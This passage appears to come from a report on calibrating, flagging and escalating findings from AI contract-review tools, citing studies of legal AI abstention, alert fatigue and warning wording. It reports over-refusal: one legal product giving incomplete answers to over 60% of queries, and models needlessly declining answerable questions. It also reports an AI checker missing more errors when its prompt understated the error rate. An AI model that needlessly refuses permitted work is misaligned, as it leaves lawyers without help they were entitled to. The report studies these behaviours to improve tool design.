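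Recalibration can't fix a confidence score that ranks findings poorly. A correction that only stretches or squeezes the scale leaves the findings in the same order, so the lawyer would still check the same ones first. Deußer and colleagues show this with two sets of clauses. On unfair clauses in online terms of service, Jev's average AUROC was 0.994 but its cut-offs were wrong, and choosing new ones from 1,000 labelled examples raised its F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75. On the void German clauses, the same procedure left the F1 score at 0.20, because no cut-off can separate clauses that the model has ranked in the wrong order.

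Correcting confidence separately for each type of finding can change the order of the findings, and this may be the best use of a firm's labels. Suppose the 200 findings at 95% consisted of 140 about dates and governing law, of which 138 were right, and 60 about liability caps, of which only 32 were right. The tool should then show about 99% for the first group and 53% for the caps. A lawyer with time to check 100 findings would check all 60 caps and 40 of the findings at 70%, and would find about 40 errors instead of 30. The 53% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but even 66% is far below 95%.

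The firm will have to repeat some of this work whenever the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the way the tool queries it. A new sample of 50 findings is enough to reveal a large shift, such as findings marked "95%" that are now right only 75% of the time. If the vendor's contract with the firm allows it to change models without notice, the firm will find it hard to rely on any calibration it has measured.

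## Deciding when to answer, flag, decline or escalate

A well-calibrated tool might give a finding a 95% chance of being right. Whether a lawyer should spend twelve minutes checking it also depends on the value of the lawyer's time, how much harm an error would do, and how likely the lawyer is to catch it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a finding is wrong, *R* the cost of checking it, *W* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *d* the lawyer's catch rate on flagged findings. If the tool doesn't flag the finding and the lawyer accepts it, the expected cost is *p* × *W*. If the tool does flag it, the lawyer pays for the check and still misses some errors, so the expected cost is *R* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *W*. Flagging is cheaper when:

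> *p* > *R* / (*d* × *W*)

Suppose a check takes 12 minutes of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, so *R* is $80. If an uncaught error costs $4,000 and the lawyer catches 60% of flagged errors, the threshold is 80 / (0.6 × 4,000), or 3.3%. The tool should therefore flag any finding with less than 96.7% confidence.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the standard version of this rule, which leaves out the catch rate and would set the threshold at 2%. That version suits a reviewer who never misses anything. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a similar rule that allows for reviewers' mistakes, for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

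A lower catch rate raises the threshold, because a check that misses more errors is less useful. At the 28% catch rate from the basic version of the non-disclosure experiment, the tool should flag only findings with more than a 7.1% chance of error. Making the check easier would be better than raising the threshold, because it both raises *d* and lowers *R*.

Checking can also introduce errors. Reviewers in that experiment overturned many correct answers, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes such mistakes in the cost of review. If a lawyer wrongly changes one correct finding in 50, at a cost of $1,000 each time, the threshold in the example rises from 3.3% to about 4.1%.

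*W* is the hardest number to estimate. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that lawyers can't decide how far to rely on an AI tool without knowing how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies of legal AI mostly measure how often it fails. A firm will have to estimate the cost of an error from its own claims and disputes, and should discount it because most misread clauses never matter. For example, if a misread clause has a 2% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, *W* is $4,000.

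### Different thresholds for different clauses

The cost of an error varies far more between clauses than the cost of a check does. The figures below keep *R* at $80 and *d* at 0.6:

| Finding | Cost of an uncaught error | Flag below this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice address | $400 | 66.7% |
| Renewal date | $4,000 | 96.7% |
| Liability cap | $40,000 | 99.67% |

A wrong notice address usually costs little, because anyone sending a formal notice will probably look up the address again. A wrong liability cap has only a 2% chance of mattering in this example, but if it does, the company loses $2 million. A tool that flags anything below 95% confidence would flag an address at 90%, which isn't worth $80 to check, but would not flag a cap at 96%, where the expected loss is $1,600.

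In practice, no confidence score can meet the threshold for the cap. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) estimates the number of error-free checks needed by dividing 3 by the highest acceptable error rate. That is about 90 findings for the renewal date and about 900 for the cap, all of them about caps. Few firms will ever have this evidence, so a lawyer should check every liability cap, whatever confidence the tool reports.

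*R* also varies in practice. If the tool shows the address beside its quoted source, checking it might take 36 seconds and cost $4. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1.7%, and the lawyer may as well do it while reading. A flag costs much more when it sends the lawyer back through the whole contract.

If a tool's probabilities are wrong, it is usually better for them to be too pessimistic. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and the reviewer decides how long to look. A reviewer who thinks the tool errs ten times less often than it does loses the equivalent of up to 33.5 minutes per task, counting the harm from the extra errors missed. One who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes. The model doesn't account for people tiring of warnings, which weakens the case for pessimism.

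Lijo also tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for misplaced trust by having it check 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, but missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs when the prompt gave a rate of 3%. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. Lawyers may behave differently, but a firm that uses a second model as a checker should be careful about what it tells that model.

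### When to decline instead

A flagged answer still influences the lawyer who reads it. If the tool declines, the lawyer has to work out the answer from the contract, which takes longer but avoids the influence of a wrong suggestion. Suppose the lawyer's work costs $200 and the lawyer is wrong 5% of the time. With *W* at $4,000, the expected cost of declining is $400. The expected cost of a flagged answer is $80 plus $1,600 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, so declining is cheaper when *p* is above 20%.

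In this example, the tool should answer plainly below 3.3%, flag the answer between 3.3% and 20%, and decline above 20%. The $200 and the 5% are guesses, and the calculation holds only if somebody then reads the contract. A lawyer with no time to read it may leave the question out.

These cut-offs may not carry over from one kind of question to another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate checker to decide which of a model's answers to release. On trivia questions like those in its training set, the checker released 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, declining every time would have scored better than using the checker.

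A tool can also decline so often that it is of little use. In the 2024 tests of legal research products by Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries. Incomplete answers included refusals and answers without supporting citations.

### What models do when the right answer is missing

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) measured both ways of getting this wrong, using 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a dataset of US court opinions. In each passage, a court cites an earlier case, and the dataset hides the holding, the court's short statement of what that case decided. A model has to pick the hidden holding from five with similar wording. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

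Six of the ten models were generative models, which write text. The other four were decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each option. When the right holding was missing, the generative models still picked a holding 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, the most cautious decision model, did so 30% of the time, but it also declined 26% of the questions whose right holding was there. Results for six of the ten models show the range:

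| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Ordinary accuracy figures don't show these differences. On the original test, where the right holding is always present, pplx-decider and Gemini were each right about 88% of the time. When the right holding was removed, pplx-decider picked a wrong one far more often than Gemini did.

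Jev made few wrong picks partly because it declined more often in general. Gemini did better than any decision model at the same level of caution. When Demir adjusted pplx-decider to decline needlessly as often as Gemini, it recognised 57.7% of the missing holdings, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. The practical advantage of a decision model is that a firm can make this adjustment, because the model returns a probability for "none of these" and the firm chooses the cut-off. The generative models in the study returned only an answer. They were also mostly cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so the 38% to 86% range shouldn't be applied to the strongest models of late 2026.

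A pilot on 1,000 passages tested whether a generative model could provide a usable confidence score. The model, GPT-6 Luna, picked a holding in 60% of the cases where none was right, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence cut its wrong picks to about the level that a decision model's veto achieved. But a firm would need labelled examples to find the right cut-off for its own model.

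### Requiring two models to agree

Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. Needless reviews, in which a question went to a person even though the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Running the second model added only about 1% to the cost of running the first.

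The agreement rule removed 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions and added 9.7 needless reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. Demir knows of no measured figure for this ratio and tried 1, 5 and 10. At a ratio of 5, some combination of the two models was best for every pair tested. At 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

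The 12.7% understates how much work reaches the lawyer, because it leaves out the 31% of test questions whose right holding really was missing. Even if every remaining wrong citation came from that group, the lawyer would still get no usable answer on about a third of all questions. A real research tool would probably fail to find the right case less often, so its lawyers would have fewer questions to answer themselves.

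Demir's last experiment is useful to firms that can't send client documents to an outside service. Demir used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Qwen3-8B, an open model that a firm can run itself, was trained on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 passages, without the right answers. This took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. Qwen's accuracy with the "none of these" option rose from 43.6% to 63.8%, almost equal to Jev's 63.9%, and its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025.

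It also picked up Jev's tendency to decline, and declined 24.6% of the questions it could have answered. Training on the right answers instead raised accuracy to 74.9% and cut needless declining to 7.2%, but it also raised the rate of citing a wrong case when none fits from 31.2% to 38.1%. A firm choosing between the two versions by accuracy alone would pick the one that makes this error more often.

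### From case law to contracts

The ranking of models on case law does not carry over to contracts. Jev was the most cautious model on case law, but Zhang and colleagues found it much less accurate than Claude Sonnet 5 on statements that a non-disclosure agreement did not mention. A buyer can't assume a model that declines sensibly in legal research will notice that a contract has no assignment clause.

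Demir's method carries over to contract review. A firm can delete the assignment clause from some contracts, leave it in others, and count separately how often the tool invents a clause and how often it misses one. Requiring two models to agree should also help, except where both make the same mistake. Shared mistakes must account for the 9.4% of wrong citations that remained in Demir's test, since both models had to choose the same wrong holding.

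A needless refusal also creates less work for the lawyer in contract review than in legal research. The lawyer usually has the contract open already, but may have to search a large body of case law when a research tool declines. However, a contract report with 50 findings has room for many more needless refusals.

### What too many flags do

At the 3.3% threshold, a finding that only just qualifies for a flag is correct 29 times out of 30. Flagging it is worthwhile in theory, but a lawyer who keeps checking correct findings will start to ignore flags.

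Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, describes alert fatigue as a decline in doctors' responses to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. At two large medical centres, the share of allergy alerts that doctors overrode rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue from one type of alert may also spread to others. In a contract tool, weak flags about ambiguity could lead lawyers to ignore a good flag about a missing schedule.

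Doctors are right to override many alerts, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found that 92% were clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them.

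*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing alerts can become a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the few that matter. Doctors do seem to take some account of the stakes. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors in an emergency department overrode 69% of alerts for the least severely ill patients and 57%, still more than half, for the most severely ill.

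These rates shouldn't be used as forecasts for lawyers, because a drug alert interrupts a doctor in the middle of an order, while a contract report usually presents its flags together and lets the lawyer choose where to start. False alarms are a similar problem in both settings, though. Williams describes a legal citation checker that caught 83% of errors but flagged more correct citations than wrong ones.

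The threshold rule doesn't account for fatigue, because it treats each finding separately and assumes that *d* stays the same. Suppose a report has 100 findings and eight errors. If the tool flags ten findings, including five of the errors, and the lawyer catches 60% of those errors, the lawyer corrects three. If it flags 50 findings, including seven of the errors, but the lawyer is now skimming and catches only 30% of those errors, the lawyer corrects about two.

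Each check a busy lawyer makes also delays other work, so it costs more than the lawyer's time at the hourly rate. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, includes this delay and finds that the threshold for checking should rise as the queue grows. If *R* doubles to $160 the night before a signing, the threshold rises to 6.7% for the renewal date but only to 0.67% for the liability cap, so the lawyer should still check the cap.

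### Limiting flags without hiding serious ones

To reduce the number of flags, it is better to rank findings by what a check is expected to save, *p* × *d* × *W* − *R*, than to raise one confidence cut-off for the whole report. Raising the cut-off is simpler, but it could remove the flag on a liability cap and keep the one on a notice address. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves that if reviewers have time for a fixed number of cases, choosing those with the largest expected savings gives the lowest total cost. If the number of flags has to fall from 20 to ten, the ten with the largest expected savings stay.

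With the earlier figures, a notice address with a 20% chance of error has an expected saving of −$32, so the tool shouldn't flag it. A liability cap with a 2% chance of error has an expected saving of $400, so it belongs near the top of the list even though the tool is only a tenth as likely to be wrong about it.

Several flags often have one cause. If five findings depend on Schedule 3, the tool should request the schedule once and list the five findings under that request. This cuts the number of flags without removing any information.

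Before a firm switches off a type of flag that lawyers keep dismissing, someone should check a sample of the dismissed flags against the contracts, because tired lawyers dismiss good flags too. Findings without flags should stay in the report, and a lawyer should check a few at random from each batch. Otherwise, nobody will know which errors the threshold misses.

### Whether checking cancels the savings

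If lawyers have to check everything, a review tool may save them no time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that efficiency gains from AI in legal practice create a correspondingly greater need to verify its output, so the net value will often be negligible. In Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Stephen Embry and Melissa Rogozinski give the example of a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI tool does it at once and cites 25 cases, but confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more.

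The same can happen with a contract. Suppose a lawyer could read the supply agreement unaided in six hours, for $2,400. If a tool produces 50 findings and each costs $80 to check, checking them all costs $4,000, so on these figures Yuvaraj is right. Checking only ten flagged findings costs $800, which is $1,600 less than reading the agreement unaided. But if each uncaught error costs $4,000, the tool saves money only if it leads to fewer than 0.4 extra uncaught errors per contract.

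Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply to Yuvaraj from a practitioner's standpoint, objects that lawyers already check everything, including junior colleagues' memos, that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes, and that Yuvaraj's 28-page paper gives transactional and in-house lawyers only a paragraph. These are fair points, although the reply has little timing data of its own. A commenter answers that checking an invented case is unlike checking a colleague's memo, because a lawyer can search for a long time before concluding that the case doesn't exist. The commenter adds that lawyers must also look for what the AI left out.

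Invented cases are a smaller problem in contract review, but omissions are a bigger one because, as Williams argues, lawyers can find them only by redoing the work. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for findings such as "there is no assignment clause" and weakest for a renewal date quoted with its clause. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where checking is light, from core legal work, where it is heavy.

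The best measured evidence that lawyers can check a tool's work and still save time comes from the default judgment trial, in which law students did both. On requirements that involved searching long documents, Worledge and colleagues found that the tool cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), a language model graded answers to questions about contracts so that people could review only some of them. This cut the projected review time for one person from 8.25 hours to 5.45, but the projection doesn't account for the harm from errors in the answers that nobody reviewed.

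Lijo shows that checking an AI's work reduces the time it saves but doesn't necessarily cancel the saving. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version. Even an instant, perfect AI would make the expert at most 3.7 times faster if the expert still reviewed its work. Lijo also divides the time a tool saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. By this measure, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

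All of these comparisons assume that a lawyer would otherwise have done the work. When a firm uses a tool on thousands of leases that the client would never have paid anyone to read, even partly checked findings may be better than none. Yuvaraj's argument is much weaker there, provided the client knows how little the findings have been checked.

### Choosing an action

The right action also depends on the source of the doubt, as the table below shows. "Higher stakes" means an error costly enough to lower the flagging threshold below 1%, a level few firms could verify. With *R* at $80 and *d* at 0.6, that is any error costing more than about $13,000.

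| Source of doubt | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may have misread clear wording | Answer and quote the clause; flag if the chance of error is above the threshold | Answer with a flag, or decline if an error is likely |
| The tool found no such clause | Answer and list the documents searched; flag if similar contracts usually have the clause | Answer with a flag; a lawyer reads the contract to confirm |
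| Lawyers could read the clause differently | Answer with a flag that gives the other reading | Give the rival readings and the result of each; escalate if the client must choose |
| A document is missing | Ask for it and answer whatever doesn't depend on it | Ask for it and decline the affected question until it arrives |
| The law is unsettled or foreign | Answer with a flag that states which law the answer assumes | Decline and escalate to a lawyer qualified in that law |
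| The question is a commercial choice | Answer from the playbook | Escalate to the person who can accept the risk |

A single finding may need more than one action. On clause 12, the tool should first ask for Schedule 3, then decline to say whether the cap covers data breaches and give the competing readings of "the preceding year".

### Colour-graded playbooks

Some published review instructions already sort findings into actions. According to *How the Anthropic Legal Plugin Works* (Obiajulu, 2026), Anthropic released a legal plugin for its Claude models on 30 January 2026 with openly licensed instructions. Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill* instructs the model to compare each important clause with the company's playbook and give it a colour. GREEN means the clause is acceptable without negotiation. YELLOW means it is outside the standard position but negotiable, and the model should propose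 new wording with a fallback. RED means it is outside the acceptable range or meets an escalation trigger, so a senior lawyer, outside counsel or a business decision-maker should review it.

If a playbook sets a liability cap of 12 months' fees, the instructions give a cap of 18 months as an example of GREEN, a cap of six months as YELLOW and uncapped liability as RED. These examples are concrete enough for a firm to adapt. The instructions also sensibly require the model to work out which side the user is on and read the whole contract before flagging anything. The model must disclose when it has no playbook and is using general commercial standards.

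But the colours measure how far a clause departs from the playbook, not the model's confidence in its reading of the clause. If the customer's playbook specifies a cap of 12 months' fees, clause 12 could easily be rated GREEN (no negotiation needed) despite its ambiguous period and the missing schedule. The format for proposed edits has fields for the current wording, rationale, priority and fallback, but none for confidence or an alternative reading.

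The examples also need adjusting for each side. A supplier should worry if its own liability is uncapped, but the customer may welcome that. A model that applied the RED example literally would send the customer's senior lawyer a term that favours the customer.

Anthropic's *legal-risk-assessment skill* comes closer to the threshold rule, because it scores both the severity and the likelihood of a legal risk from 1 to 5. But the likelihood score covers only the chance that the risk will happen, and a model could score that carefully after misreading the clause. The skill also requires outside counsel in some situations, including active litigation, government investigations and possible criminal liability. Fixed triggers like these are useful because they don't depend on the model's confidence.

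A LegalZoom plugin listed in Anthropic's directory uses the same three colours and adds confidence scores and a route to a licensed attorney. Keeping colour and confidence separate is the right design if the scores are calibrated. The scores matter most for GREEN findings, because a clause that the tool wrongly marks GREEN may get no further attention before signature, while somebody will probably read one that it wrongly marks RED.

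### Who receives an escalation

An escalation should go to a named person who can settle the question, and who that is depends on the source of doubt. Whoever holds the deal file can find a missing Schedule 3, and the lawyer who negotiated clause 12 may know what the parties discussed. A California lawyer should answer a question about California law. The client should decide whether to accept a £300,000 cap, probably through the executive whose budget would bear the loss. Sending everything to the most senior lawyer is simpler, but it creates a queue and leaves that lawyer making commercial choices for the client.

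Anthropic's separate escalation instructions, reproduced on skills.sh as *escalation-flagger*, follow this approach. The model looks up the issue in the company's table of who may approve what and names a person or role, avoiding vague terms such as "legal leadership". It then drafts a message covering what the contract and the playbook say, the options, a recommendation and a date for the decision. The lawyer decides whether to send it.

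That list works well for questions about authority, such as who may approve a low cap. When the question is about doubt, the reviewer also needs the evidence. Lonkar would give a reviewer the exact source text and its location, the tool's interpretation, its confidence and the result of any consistency check. For a contract, the message should also name any document the tool lacked and state what would change the answer.

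Suppose the supply agreement is still unsigned, and Schedule 3 has arrived and doesn't mention liability. The lawyer might send this to the customer's finance director:

> We need your decision by 20 June on whether we can accept the supplier's liability cap. Clause 12 limits it to "the fees paid in the preceding year". Depending on how "preceding year" is read, the cap for a claim in October 2026 could be £100,000 or £300,000, based on the fees you expect to pay. You have estimated that a data breach could cost £2 million. Our playbook position is a separate cap of at least £1 million for data breaches, and we recommend asking for that. The alternative is to define the year as the 12 months before the claim and insure against losses above the cap. Clause 12 and Schedule 3 are attached.

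The finance director can answer this question without reading the whole agreement. Until someone answers it, the tool should show the finding as unresolved in every new version of the report. If the deadline passes without an answer, the question should go to a named deputy, because the director's silence doesn't mean the company has accepted the cap.

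## Wording and placing a warning so that lawyers act on it

A flag is useful only if the lawyer then checks the contract. The warnings "This clause may be open to interpretation" and "Clause 12 could cap the claim at £100,000 or £300,000" may express the same doubt, but only the second shows the lawyer what to check and why.

Few experiments on the form of warnings have included lawyers. Most asked members of the public or students to answer medical or trivia questions. One large trial of highlighting used law students, and a small earlier one used two legally trained reviewers, but neither included a warning. The research is therefore more useful for ruling out bad designs than for predicting how many errors a lawyer would catch.

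### Hedged wording

Much of the later work builds on a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In one group, some answers opened with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". That group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges, and was more accurate (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Impersonal hedges, such as "it's unclear, but it seems like", had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

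People who never saw the AI's answers scored 74.2%, so the hedges did little more than offset the harm from the AI's unreliable answers. The hedges also made people less inclined to use the system.

The exact phrase makes a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings, including these:

| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
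|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But people relied on "most likely", which a careful lawyer might write to signal doubt, as often as on "I am sure". Almost everyone rejected answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe", so a correct answer worded that way would usually be wasted.

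In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar test with 45 bilingual speakers for each language they compared with English. Participants saw a trivia question and only the opening words of an answer, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on confident openings about 65% of the time, and even more often on plain statements with no sign of confidence or doubt. Readers therefore treat a finding with no hedge as a confident one.

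These participants had only the wording to judge by, whereas a lawyer also sees the finding and the clause, so the choice of phrase probably matters less in contract review. The same people discounted hedges more in Japanese than in English, so an international firm shouldn't assume that a translated flag works as well as the original.

### What a model means by "very likely"

If the tool's model generates its own hedges, the lawyer also needs to know what probability each one represents. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such phrases from psychology research, with the probability people attach to each. People put "toss-up" at 50% and "definite" at 99%. The values are based on an average of 336 ratings per phrase.

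Models often used the phrases differently from people. For example, when they wrote "possible", they tended to be much more certain than a person would be. A lawyer who reads "it is possible that the cap covers data breaches" might therefore think the tool is less certain than it is. When GPT-4o's phrases were read with their human meanings, they were worse than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on a set of school mathematics problems. The models in this comparison are old by late 2026 standards.

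One remedy is to translate each model's expressions of uncertainty into probabilities. Duan and colleagues estimated these from how often the answers containing each phrase were right. A firm could do the same with a sample of checked findings, as it would with a vendor's "high", "medium" and "low" labels.

But the confidence behind a hedge may vary with the kind of question. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged these estimates for each hedge. Averages from one set of questions predicted GPT-5's confidence on new questions of the same kind with an error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but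 the error rose to 0.26 on other kinds of question. A phrase that a firm has measured on non-disclosure agreements might therefore reflect a different level of confidence in a supply agreement.

Confidence also differed little from one hedge to another. Within a set of questions, the confidence behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases typically varied by only about 8% of its average. For several models, much of the useful information was in whether the model hedged at all, rather than in which hedge it used.

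Letting the tool's own software choose the wording of a warning is safer than leaving it to the model. The software can turn a measured score into one of two or three fixed phrases, so that "needs checking" always means the same thing.

It is less clear whether the lawyer should see a percentage instead. Liu and Cohan cite studies in which verbal expressions of confidence helped people judge a model's credibility better than numbers did. A calibrated percentage has a stable meaning, unlike a hedge, but it doesn't explain the doubt. The tool should probably use the percentage to decide which findings to flag and in what order, and state the reason for doubt in the flag itself.

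### How much of the answer to mark

A warning can apply to a whole answer, to one step in its reasoning or to a single word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared the three. They recruited 192 people in the United States with degrees but no medical job, and gave each eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of three displays:

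- a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

More detail didn't make people more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty information. They agreed more often with both wrong and right answers, so the shading didn't help them tell the two apart. One plausible explanation is that a few red words make the rest look safe. The shading may also have marked the wrong things, because a model's uncertainty can be about wording, such as whether to use "supplier" or "vendor", rather than about the facts. On clause 12, the model might write "12 months before the claim" with near-certainty, so the real problem would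 go unshaded.

People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as those who didn't, but they checked its answers less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people without the diagram, and ran a web search on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Some seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, although its percentages came from the same model as the answer. The drop in checking may be less harmful than it looks, because people who saw the diagram searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%).

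The single percentage did not significantly change agreement or checking, but it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was highest with no display (65.7%) and lowest with the single percentage (61.7%).

Villavicencio and colleagues changed the graphics along with the level of detail, so a plainer version of the diagram might have worked differently. They also used the model's overconfident scores without correcting them. The experiment is good evidence against shading words by their probability, but weaker evidence against having the tool mark phrases that lawyers could read in two ways.

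### Labels and reasons

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared labels such as "low confidence" with fuller notes. Eighteen students aged 18 to 26 each checked two long AI-written texts on subjects such as biography and science, with a limit of five checks per text. For one text, they saw a low, medium or high label on each sentence. For the other, they used U-Lens, which ranked the doubtful passages, explained how each might be wrong and suggested how to check it.

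Participants took 22 minutes on average to finish the task with U-Lens and 29 with only labels. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with labels. Their notes for the next person scored 3.6 out of 5 with U-Lens and 2.8 with labels. Their judgements were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with labels, but the group was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

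One participant's complaint about labels applies to many contract tools: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" But U-Lens also chose and ranked the passages, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from the wording of the notes. A contract tool that flagged the wrong clauses would not save this much time, even if it explained them well.

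A second experiment suggests that the wording itself matters. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in an AI assistant's advice to 180 members of the public about everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Afterwards they revealed each mistake and asked whether the person had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing.

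People may misremember what they noticed, especially once they know the answer, but the gap between 24% and 90% is very large. A vague hedge produces, at best, the same kind of suspicion, and most of these people did not act on theirs.

### Quotations, explanations and highlights

Unlike an explanation, which gives reasons to believe a finding, a quotation lets the lawyer test it. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were right. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations increased reliance but links to sources helped people reject wrong answers. Explanations and links both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

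A linked source helps only the readers who open it. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot with 21 people, six spotted a mistake they could find by comparing the advice with requirements on the same screen, but only one spotted a mistake that contradicted a linked source. A contract tool should therefore show the words of the clause next to its finding. If the clause's "the fees paid in the preceding year" appears directly above the tool's "the 12 months before the claim", the lawyer can see without clicking that the tool added "before the claim".

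Hedges may encourage people to open sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, people opened the source for 70% of answers when the wording included "I'm not sure", up from 30%. When they opened a source that was unrelated, they accepted the answer only 16% of the time. The pilot had six participants, so its results only justify running a proper trial.

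Citations can also persuade people who never open them. Sohn and colleagues cite findings that a citation can raise trust even when it is irrelevant. Chatbots often appeal to authority without giving a source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 real exchanges between people and chatbots. Among the answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% included a web address. "This is market standard" has the same problem in a contract report, because it sounds like evidence but gives the lawyer nothing to read.

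Biswas and Lin also looked at what people typed next. Hedged answers were slightly more likely to lead to a request for support than to an outright challenge. The records don't show whether anybody opened a source or searched elsewhere.

The best evidence from people with legal training is a trial with 206 law students. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked the students questions about three legal complaints and shaded the words that had most influenced an AI model. Shading alone cut the average time by 30%, from 1,338 seconds to 941. The model's one-sentence summary saved no time by itself, and students who had both were slower than those who had only the shading.

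The summaries had little chance of helping because the questions were about details such as the state where a company had its address for service. One summary covered only the defendant's attempt to collect a debt by giving false information. A fuller summary from a current model might well save time.

Highlights need to mark the right words. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. Shading the words that had influenced the model cut the time per summary from 148 seconds to 83, but shading the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time.

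None of this shows that highlights help people catch mistakes. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged ready to publish, and similar highlights did not protect the legal staff who checked non-disclosure agreements. A contract tool should use highlights to take the lawyer to the relevant words quickly, and display a separate explanation of why those words need checking.

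### Making the lawyer think first

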